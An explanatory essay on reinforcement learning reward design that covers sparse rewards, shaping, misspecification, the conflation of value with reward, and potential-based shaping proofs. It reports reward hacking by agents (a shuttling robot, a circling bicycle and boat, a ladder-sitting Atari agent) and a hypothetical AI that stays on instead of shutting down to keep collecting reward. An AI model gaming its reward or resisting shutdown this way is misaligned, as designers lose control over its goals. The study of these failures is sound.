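# Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse true reward: when the true objective stays in charge and when it does not

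## The case for separating the true reward from the learning aids

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program or a person gives it a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in later attempts. Engineers use the method on game-playing programs, robots, experimental driving systems and large language models. In many of these tasks, the outcome the designers care about comes late, such as a won game, a drive that ends at its destination or a correct final answer. A reward for that outcome alone measures the right thing, but the agent learns slowly from it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps they believe lead towards success, though they have less reason to trust these than the reward for success itself. They hope that if they keep the two kinds separate, the trustworthy reward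 will determine what counts as success and the others will only speed up learning. Whether this works depends on what "separate" means and on four assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Policy, return and value in a ten-step corridor

As an example, a robot starts in a corridor with a charging dock ten steps ahead. At each move it can step forward or back. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move, and the attempt ends at the dock or after ten moves. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its moves, such as always stepping forward or tossing a coin each time.

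The return is the total reward from an attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ are the rewards for the first, second and third moves, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the robot that always steps forward gets a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, because its single point arrives on the tenth move. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train language models with reinforcement learning, reports that nearly all of them set γ to 1. This removes discounting, so the return equals the final reward however long the response is.

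The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there on, and it depends on the policy. The state one step short of the dock, with one move left, has a value of 1 for the robot that always goes forward and 0.5 for the robot that tosses a coin. The starting state has a value of 0.39 for the first robot and about 0.0004 for the second.

The reward for standing one step short of the dock is still zero. The position is valuable only because of where it leads, and forgetting this causes a good deal of trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes her means for her end will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream. The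 paper defines conflation as a reward function treating the value of a state as if it were reward.

### Why a reward that is nearly always zero teaches slowly

The coin-tossing robot reaches the dock about once in 1,024 attempts. The other attempts all score zero, so the algorithm cannot rank them. Nine good steps followed by a bad one score the same as ten moves spent bumping into the back wall. If the corridor length and the number of moves allowed both double, the robot succeeds about once in a million attempts.

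Yang and colleagues describe the same arithmetic in language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is typically zero until the response ends. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, and the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A trained language model starts out far better than a coin, but even one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only about 36% of the time, and 200 steps about once in 28,500 tries. When the model does succeed, the single reward at the end doesn't show which steps led to it.

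### Two senses of "sparse"

In the corridor, the reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, but every attempt is scored. In other tasks, someone has to measure the reward and does so for only some attempts. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and each measurement requires an expensive medical test. The agent in that framework chooses when to request a measurement.

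*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general version. At each step, a "monitor" either passes the reward on to the agent unchanged or hides it. In the paper's example, a human supervisor leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task is the same, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

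When the true reward is merely delayed, each attempt still ends with a true score, which may show that an aid has led the agent astray. But when the true reward is rarely measured, the agent goes through whole attempts with only the aids as reward. Some outcomes may never be observed. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that no amount of practice then guarantees the best policy, because the agent cannot learn that an action is best if it never sees what the action earns. Their algorithm assumes the worst about every reward that stays hidden.

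### Auxiliary rewards and misspecification

An auxiliary reward is any reward that designers add to the sparse true reward to speed or steer learning. Reward shaping means adding auxiliary rewards for intermediate steps thought to lead to success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping the steering wheel straight, for distance from surrounding vehicles and for overtaking. For language models, Yang and colleagues report auxiliary rewards for response length, format, style, grammar and progress through the steps of a problem.

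The simplest approach is to give the algorithm the sum of the true and auxiliary rewards. If J is a policy's average true return and H is its average auxiliary return, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest J + H, while the designers want the one with the highest J.

A reward can be frequent without being auxiliary. Brad Knox, a researcher on reward design, gives an example in his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In a small grid world, the aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it arrives. That reward comes at every step but is still the true one, since the return is the negative of the time taken. A reward is auxiliary when its purpose is to help the agent learn. The distinction is less clear when nobody has written down the true objective, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) concede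 about driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between how a reward ranks behaviours and how the designers would rank them. The same slides contain a harmless-looking reward with this fault, which gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. If we add it to the corridor's reward for docking and remove the ten-move limit, a robot one step short of the dock can step in, collect 2 points (one for the step, one for the dock) and end the attempt. It can also shuttle back and forth for ever, which earns a discounted total of about 4.7 points at γ = 0.9. The best policy under the combined reward therefore never docks, although the true reward is still part of the sum and still accurate. A robot that learned to shuttle would be reward hacking, which means gaining reward through behaviour that does not serve the true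 objective.

### The textbook advice, and a difficulty with it

The standard textbooks advise against intermediate rewards. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. It can maximise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They would reward a clean floor instead, and they recommend designing the measure around "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook gives almost the same advice, as Knox and colleagues note, and adds that knowledge about how to do a task belongs in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of value. In chess, this means rewarding a program for winning but not for taking pieces, since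 it may otherwise find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

Under another reward from Knox's grid world, the agent loses a point only when it takes a step that does not bring it closer to the goal. The best policy under this reward does go to the goal, but the designer had to know the way there to write the reward. The reward is also wrong if someone moves the goal or if the designer misjudged which steps lead there. A penalty for time taken stays correct in both cases.

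One objection to the rule is that it does nothing about slow learning, and practitioners have not followed it. The survey of motion planning repeats the advice and warns that a reward for staying near the lane centre can combine with safety rewards to produce a car that trails other vehicles at low speed. The survey also says that shaping remains effective in practice, but that its side effects need careful examination.

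A deeper objection is that the rule assumes the learner can make good use of its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separated the designer's "objective reward" from the "internal reward" that the agent learns from, and searched for the internal reward that produced the most objective reward. In one of their simulations, a bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward of 1 point per worm, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.006). With an internal reward that mostly rewarded actions it had not taken recently, it ate 0.0745. A bird that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate 0.115.

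A limited learner sometimes achieves more of what its designers want when it is given a reward other than the true one. In a companion experiment, this advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the most the task required. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited learner would never need a reward other than the designers' own. Even on their account, designers need the true reward because they have no other way to tell which internal reward worked.

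### What "separate" can mean

Knox and colleagues recommend a middle course, which is to define the true reward and any shaping reward separately and report both returns. This is one of at least six ways to keep the two apart, which differ considerably in what the learning algorithm receives.

- Separate formulas. Designers write two reward functions, record both returns and add them together for training. Knox argues that this makes the problem clearer and easier to debug, and allows each reward its own discount factor. If the two share a discount factor, the algorithm can work from the sum alone, exactly as if there had been one formula.
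- Separate weights. The algorithm maximises J + wH, and the designers choose w. In the corridor any w below about 0.27 makes docking the best policy again. That figure comes from solving the corridor on paper, which nobody can do for a real task.
- A constraint. The algorithm may raise H only among policies whose J stays above a set level.
- A schedule. The weight w shrinks during training, so that the last stretch runs on the true reward alone.
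- Separate policies. One policy learns with the aids and gathers experience; another learns from that experience on the true reward alone, and the designers deploy the latter.
- A gate. The auxiliary reward pays out only when the final outcome is correct, or in proportion to how correct it is.

A designer who has done only the first of these can truthfully call the rewards separate, and the robot will still shuttle.

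### Four premises

The claim that separation keeps imperfect aids from distorting the result can be set out as an argument.

A. Accuracy: the sparse reward ranks outcomes as the designers intend, and they have written it down apart from the aids.

B. Non-interference: the aids do not change which policy is best.

C. Attainment: training gets close to that policy.

D. Transmission: what the system pursues in new situations is what the sparse reward ranks.

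If all four hold, the aids affect how fast the system learns and leave no mark on what it ends up doing or pursuing.

An accurate reward must do more than put outcomes in the right order. Knox supposes a driving reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which ranks the three correctly. A car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 4, so the reward favours it over a parked car, but the person in Knox's example would not. Premise A must therefore cover gambles over outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. The clause about writing J down also matters, because unless somebody can compute J without the aids, there is nothing to check the trained system against.

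When the algorithm maximises the sum J + H, Premise B requires that the policies with the highest J + H be exactly those with the highest J. This is usually called policy invariance, and there are proofs of it for auxiliary rewards built from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. With a constraint, a schedule or separate policies, there may be no fixed sum to maximise. B then requires that whatever the algorithm is searching for at the end be a best policy by J. In both cases B concerns only the top of the ranking, so two mediocre policies could change places without violating it.

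Attainment (C) is a claim about training, whereas B is a claim about rewards. C requires that the designers' actual algorithm and computing budget produce a policy whose J is within a small, known amount of J*, the highest true return any policy can earn. The learning aids are there to help satisfy this premise. Without them, the coin-tossing robot may run out of attempts before it ever reaches the dock, in which case it will have learned nothing from the sparse reward, even if that reward satisfies A perfectly.

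Premises A to C cover only the situations that come up in training. If the dock is always at the far end of the corridor during training, a robot that has learned to go to the dock earns the same return as one that has learned to walk forward. If the dock is then moved behind the starting point, the second robot walks away from it. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Premise D has to rule this out in places where nobody will be computing a reward. Training scores cannot do that in this example because they are the same for both robots, and an auxiliary reward for forward steps would not distinguish them either.

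## How a flawed intermediate reward changes which behaviour is best

The robot that shuttles in front of its dock shows that Premise B, non-interference, can fail when designers simply add an auxiliary reward to the true one. A two-line argument gives an upper limit on how much true return they can lose and shows when they will lose none, although in many tasks the limit is too loose to be useful.

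### The most that an added reward can cost

Suppose training finds the policy that maximises J + λH, where λ is the weight on the auxiliary reward (the w of the corridor example). Call this policy π, and call the policy with the highest true return π*. Because π maximises the sum, it scores at least as high on the sum as π* does:

J(π) + λH(π) ≥ J(π*) + λH(π*)

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ λ[H(π) − H(π*)]

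The true return lost by training on the sum (the left side) is at most the extra auxiliary return that π collects compared with the truly best policy, π*, multiplied by the auxiliary reward's weight (the right side). The bound requires no assumptions about the environment, and it holds for any policy that matches or beats π* on the sum, even if training has not found the maximum.

Designers seldom know π*, but they often know the highest and lowest auxiliary return an attempt can produce. Multiplying that range by λ gives an upper limit on the loss of true return, which they can calculate before training. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end, a designer might add a bonus of 0.1 that the agent can collect once, such as for picking up a key. The bonus can reduce the true return of the best policy by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points of success rate. If every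 policy either always succeeds or always fails, the bonus causes no loss, because any loss would be 1, which is above the limit of 0.1.

Now suppose the agent earns 0.1 for every step it spends in some promising spot, in attempts of up to 1,000 steps with no discounting. The bonus can total 100, so the bound allows a loss of up to 100 points. The task has only 1 point to lose, so the bound doesn't limit the loss.

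An agent may still reach the goal under a flawed intermediate reward, depending on how much bonus it gives up to get there. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 points for each step it spends at a promising spot, and reaching the goal earns 1 point of true reward and ends the attempt. If the spot is 20 steps from the goal, leaving in time to finish forfeits 2 points of bonus, so the best policy under the sum of the two rewards never finishes. If the spot is only 5 steps away, leaving forfeits 0.5 points, so the best policy stays there for almost the whole attempt and finishes at the last moment. That delay counts as a loss only if the true reward takes account of time.

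The size of the bonus also matters less than how much it differs between policies. If every attempt lasts exactly 1,000 steps and the agent gets 0.1 per step whatever it does, all policies get the same 100 extra points and their ranking doesn't change. If an attempt instead ends when the agent reaches the goal, the same bonus favours policies that arrive late or never, because they collect it for more steps.

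The inequality also gives a safe weight. The policy with the highest true return remains optimal as long as, for every rival, λ times the rival's gain in H is smaller than its shortfall in J. For the corridor robot one step from its dock, shuttling loses 1 point of true return and gains about 3.7 points of auxiliary return, so the threshold is 1/3.7, the 0.27 mentioned earlier. This calculation isn't possible in a real task, so designers usually lower the weight until the bad behaviour stops. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) object in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this may lose the benefit of the auxiliary reward and still offers no general guarantee. In the 1,000-step task, capping the possible loss at 0.1 means cutting the bonus to 0.0001 a step, which may barely affect learning.

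Another option is to limit how often the agent can collect early rewards. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), the agent starts to earn them 200 metres from its goal, and they rise to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counts as having arrived. Each location gives an early reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer to the goal, because the researchers wanted to stop it from lingering around the goal to keep collecting them. They acknowledge that the agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route. Their results count only the rewards for reaching the goal, so the early rewards could not inflate the scores.

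### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of a repeatable bonus going wrong comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent first had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright, a stage Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv blamed the slow learning partly on the sparse feedback.

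The next task was to ride to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage reproduced in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and that their reward function had rewarded this. The bicycle earned reward during the roughly half of each lap when it was getting closer to the goal, and lost nothing during the rest.

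In later accounts, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that circles the goal at varying distances, and Forbes and colleagues also put the circles near the goal instead of the starting point. The location changes what the case shows. A bicycle that circled just short of the goal would be a straightforward failure of Premise B, because circling there can earn more than arriving. But from the starting point, a straight ride would have earned reward all the way, whereas a circle earns it only about half the time. Circling near the start was therefore probably not the best policy even under the flawed reward. More likely, circling earned a net reward and the learner had not yet found anything better, in which case Premise C (attainment) failed as well.

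Klassen's slides also give a toy example in which the reward alone is at fault, as it was for the shuttling robot in the corridor. A step forward and a step back together earn a net 1 point, while reaching the goal earns 100. With no discounting and no time limit, a larger goal reward only increases the number of round trips needed to exceed it.

An obvious repair is to subtract as much reward for a step away from the goal as a step towards it adds. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a general form of this repair leaves the best policy unchanged. Many designers have not made it. Forbes and colleagues describe a football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (December 2016) describes a boat that earned reward for hitting targets along a racecourse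 and went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap. Knox and colleagues checked published reward functions for autonomous driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### Means and ends in a three-state example

Most of these rewards involve conflation, to which Marklund and colleagues give an exact definition that allows it to come in degrees.

They judge a policy by its average true reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting. Let r be the true reward of each state. The relative value of a state, V*, is the total reward that the best policy collects from that state onwards, over and above what its long-run average would predict. A proxy reward r̂, meaning the reward the agent is actually trained on, conflates reward and value if

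c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only stretch and shift the proxy, which never changes which policy has the higher average. The degree of conflation is β. At a β of 0.05, the proxy is 95% true reward and 5% value, and at 1 it is the value function alone. The definition assumes that r and V* are not already stretched or shifted copies of each other, since there would then be nothing to confuse.

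The example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1 and the end gives a large reward M. If the agent chooses to move from the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. Moving from the means always leads to the end, and from the end the agent always returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or the means.

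Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step, the highest average any policy can reach. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, averaging −1 point per step. Marklund and colleagues call any policy with this average severely misaligned, because no policy can do worse.

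Now suppose someone notices that the means leads to the end and changes the reward for the means from −1 to 1, which is a twentieth of M. The rewards for the other two states stay correct.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at every choice | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 1 |

Under the proxy, staying at the means earns nearly five times as much as always moving, so the worst policy under the true reward becomes the best. The distortion bound holds but is too weak to rule out this outcome, since it allows a loss of up to 1.98 per step and the actual loss is 1.19.

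This proxy is a case of conflation with β at about 0.10. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of 18.6 and the end 19.8. The means has almost as high a value because it is one certain step away from the end, although its own reward is negative. Mixing in a little of V* therefore greatly raises the reward for the means and barely changes the others. With these numbers, the best policy switches at a β of about 0.06, where the reward for the means is only 0.2, a hundredth of M. Below that point, always moving is still best and the conflation does no harm. Just above it, the true reward of the best policy drops abruptly from 0.19 to −1.

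### Why a slight error is enough

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy has an average true reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For a conflation of 1%, ε must be below 1/300 and M above 90,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary. With a conflation of 6%, they would require an M above 2,500, but the switch in the worked example comes at an M of 20.

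The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, some version of the example is extreme enough to make it ruinous. A slight degree can still be harmless in a particular version, as 5% is when M is 20 and ε is 0.01.

The paper explains the result with a triangle. Over a long run, each policy spends some fraction of its time in each of the three states. These fractions add up to 1, so each policy is a point in the triangle, with the common state at the bottom left, the means at the bottom right and the end at the top. A policy near a corner spends nearly all its time in that corner's state.

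Most of the triangle is out of reach, because no policy can get to the end more than about once in 102 steps. The reachable part is a thin triangle along the base. Two of its corners are the bottom corners of the full triangle, which represent staying in the common state and staying at the means. The third represents always moving. That policy spends 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the other two states, so its corner lies just above the bottom left one.

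A reward function is an arrow in this picture, and the best policy is the reachable point farthest in the arrow's direction. Because M is large, the true reward points almost straight up, and the best policy under it is to always move. The sliver's upper edge runs from that policy across to the means, and it is almost level because the sliver is so flat. The perpendicular to this edge therefore also points almost straight up, slightly to the right of the true reward. V* points well to the right of the perpendicular, since it assigns nearly as much value to the means as to the end. Mixing in some of V* tilts the arrow to the right, and as soon as the arrow crosses the perpendicular, the best policy jumps from one end of the sliver to the other.

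### What makes an environment sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that they expect to cause the same problem elsewhere. First, some states give a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but give well below the average reward. When both properties hold, an agent can collect a small mistaken bonus repeatedly, but can collect the large correct reward only rarely or once.

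Many tasks have the first property because reaching the goal ends the attempt, and with it all further reward. Designers can sometimes remove this property. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the robot gets frequent rewards for moving forward and keeping to the trail, but reaching the final zone does not end the attempt. Every attempt has a fixed maximum length, and standing in the final zone gives more reward per step than riding ever can. The robot therefore gets more total reward by reaching the zone sooner than by riding around to collect the riding reward. The researchers note that discounting weakens this incentive when the goal is far away, and there they rely on the riding reward to teach the robot.

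In other tasks, it is hard to keep rewarding the agent after it reaches the goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist treating patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer periods. If the reward treats a short abstention as good in itself, the AI can keep prompting short abstentions and never build up to longer ones. A cured patient leaves, so the AI receives no further reward from them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but argue that some other intermediate goal might then take its place.

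In another of their hypothetical cases, designers want an AI system to shut down. If they also reward the steps that lead towards shutdown, the system gets the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps. The same problem can arise when developers add up rewards for each step of a language model's reasoning, because a longer chain of steps may receive more total reward.

None of these cases follows from the theorem. Marklund and colleagues state that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state example and leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a flawed reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*. The two properties are a reasonable checklist for designers, but nobody has proved that an environment with both is sensitive or that one without them is safe.

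### How learning from human choices produces the same fault

So far, the designer has made the mistake. Developers often fit a reward to people's choices instead of writing one by hand. They repeatedly show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard method assumes that people compare the total reward earned within each clip.

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses a robot in a grid to explain what is wrong with the standard assumption that people judge clips of behaviour only by the reward earned in them. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the treasure in the top right corner and nothing anywhere else. Under this assumption, a person should have no preference between two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure. But most people would prefer the one in which it moves closer, because they also consider where the robot ends up.

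The second theorem in Marklund and colleagues' paper covers the simplest kind of clip, a single move. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, so the reward for that state cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states in which the clips end. The learning algorithm has no term for value, so it can fit the choice only by giving those two states different rewards, and the difference in reward exactly equals the difference in value. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. Conflation is then at its maximum, with β equal to 1, even though the people answered sensibly and the algorithm fitted their answers perfectly.

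A third theorem applies this learned reward to the three-state example, where severe misalignment no longer requires an extreme environment. With ε at 0.01, it occurs for any M above about 1.01. When M is 20, staying at the means earns 18.6 per step under the learned reward, while always moving earns 0.38. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value from them. Marklund and colleagues expect such mixtures to cause severe misalignment too, but their theorem covers only single moves.

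Marklund and colleagues find a likely real case in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. Finishing the level ends the game, whereas the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely, so the game has both of the sensitive properties. In another game, *Private Eye*, an agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it also jumped at him and missed, which suggested to them that the agent was getting learned reward for nearly catching him. They treat that as a separate fault from conflation.

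Human foresight does not always damage a learned reward. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2024 paper, also led by Knox, about a reward equal to the optimal advantage of each action, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one available. If the algorithm learns this quantity exactly, the best policies stay the same. A robot that steps back from the treasure then loses reward for the detour, so it cannot gain by stepping forward again. But in the 2024 experiments, agents trained on an approximation of the optimal advantage did poorly in a set of tasks. Also in 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed instead changing the assumption about how people judge clips. Their method scores each clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. It learns reward and value as two separate functions, and the agent would then train on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues doubt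 that any method will separate the two perfectly, and their first theorem gives reason to worry about any value left in the learned reward.

### Whether more capable agents do worse

The distortion bound and the theorems describe policies that are best under a flawed reward. A weak learner may never find such a policy, which can protect the designers. In the table above, a robot that acts by coin toss averages 0.09 of true reward. If it learns to always move, both its proxy reward and its true reward rise. If it then learns that it can stay at the means, its true reward falls to −1, but anyone watching only the proxy would see another improvement, from 0.21 to 1.

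In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this pattern in trained agents. They built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable agents typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions and warned that they make systems harder to monitor for safety, since trends measured on weaker agents may not reveal the drop. They proposed detecting aberrant policies as a research task and offered several baseline detectors.

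These 2022 results come from agents in environments that the researchers designed to contain a fault. They are evidence of what added capability does once a reward is misspecified, but little evidence of how often rewards are misspecified in practice. The word "typically" also allows for exceptions. When the flaw is too small to change which policy is best, as with 5% conflation in the three-state example, a better optimiser gets closer to the policy the designers want. With 7% conflation, it would get closer to the worst policy, and a designer who had tested the reward only on weaker agents might have seen nothing wrong with it.

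## Shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged

The distortion bound implies that an auxiliary reward cannot change which policy is best if its total is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to write such a reward without knowing the true reward or how the agent's actions change its state.

Designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

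F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the learner already uses. If potentials are positive, the agent is paid on entering a state and charged on leaving it.

### A corridor with one intermediate step

In a corridor with only three places, A, B and the goal, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, the direct two-step route from A earns a discounted reward of 0.9.

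Suppose a designer adds a plain bonus b for each step from A to B. The direct route now earns b + 0.9. A robot that shuttles between A and B forever collects b on every other step, for a discounted total of b/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26b. Shuttling is therefore the best policy when b exceeds about 0.21.

If we replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 at B and zero elsewhere, stepping from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Stepping back earns −0.5, which is −0.45 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. The step from B to the goal earns 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The direct route therefore earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9, the same as without shaping. Waiting at B doesn't help either, because each step there earns −0.05, and these penalties gradually cancel the 0.45.

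| Policy, starting from A | No shaping | Bonus of 0.3 per step from A to B | Φ(B) = 0.5 | Φ(A) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Shuttle for ever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | −2 |
| Go to B and wait | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −2 |

In the last column, the designer has mistakenly given A a higher potential than B, so the robot loses 2 points for stepping towards the goal and gains 1.8 for stepping back. This may well slow its learning, but every total falls by the same 2 points, so the direct route still leads by 0.9. Even a worse potential would not change which policy is best.

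The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. If the designer adds 0.5 for a step from A to B and subtracts 0.5 for the step back, each round trip yields a net gain of 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.9, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted more.

### Why the terms cancel

Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the shaping rewards add up to

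[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Each intermediate potential appears twice, with opposite signs and the same discount. Only the two ends survive:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it does not choose where it starts. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points depends only on those points and not on the path. The intermediate potentials cancel for every possible sequence of states, so the result holds however random the environment is.

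This is stronger than Premise B requires, because the value of every policy in a given state shifts by the same Φ(s). As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best under the true reward also falls 0.01 short under the sum. The result is also older than the work usually cited for it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

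The cancellation also explains why a state's value can do serious harm when used as a reward, as in the three-state example, but is harmless when used as a potential. If V* is the potential, an agent that stays at the means has a potential of 18.6 before and after each step, so the difference is zero.

### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. According to their abstract, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. If an added reward does not have the potential form, it changes the best policy for some environment and some true reward, though not necessarily in the designer's own environment.

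A bonus of 0.1 for stepping from A to B does not have the potential form, because the robot gains reward on each round trip. In the three-place corridor, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because the direct route earns 1.0 and shuttling between A and B earns 0.53. But if the goal is worth 0.4 instead of 1, the direct route earns 0.46, which is less than shuttling earns.

The original proof assumes that nothing is known about how the environment works, so any action might take the agent from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they may not know where the walls of a maze are, but they know that a robot cannot jump across the maze. Such knowledge might make other kinds of added reward safe.

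Jenner and colleagues proved that knowledge of this sort often doesn't help. They describe what designers know as a list of the moves that might be possible. Their theorem assumes that wherever the agent might go to either of two states, one action could lead to the first and a different action to the second. Under that condition, bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe for every true reward and every environment consistent with the list. To use any other added reward safely, designers need more specific knowledge, such as how large the true reward is compared with the bonus, which the distortion bound relies on.

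### What makes a good potential

Since any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, designers can choose one purely to speed up learning. The ideal choice is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, V* is 1 at B, 0.9 at A and 0 at the goal. Each correct step then earns exactly 0 in total, counting both true and shaping rewards. Stepping back from B earns −0.19, and waiting at A earns −0.09. The robot can therefore find the best policy by avoiding immediate losses, without looking ahead.

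With this potential, the shaped reward for an action equals its optimal advantage on average. A reward learned from people's choices therefore leaves the best policies unchanged if it exactly equals that advantage.

A designer who knew V* would have little need for reinforcement learning, so Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates of it. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the other and lost a point per step. Each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag collected. They reported that potentials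 like these substantially reduced learning time.

### Where an attempt stops

The proof dropped the term γᴺΦ(s_N) because it goes to zero in an endless attempt. But most training attempts end, and the agent's actions help determine where and when.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. From a state with zero potential, the agent can leave through one exit for a true reward of 0 or through the other for a true reward of 100. The designer gives the worthless exit a potential of 1,000 and the good one 10. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the worthless exit and 109 for the good one. Under the shaped reward, the worthless exit is best for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

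Shaping can change the best policy even when there is only one exit. If the goal in the three-place corridor has a potential of −2 and the other places have a potential of zero, the step from B to the goal earns 1 − 1.8, or −0.8, so the best policy is never to finish.

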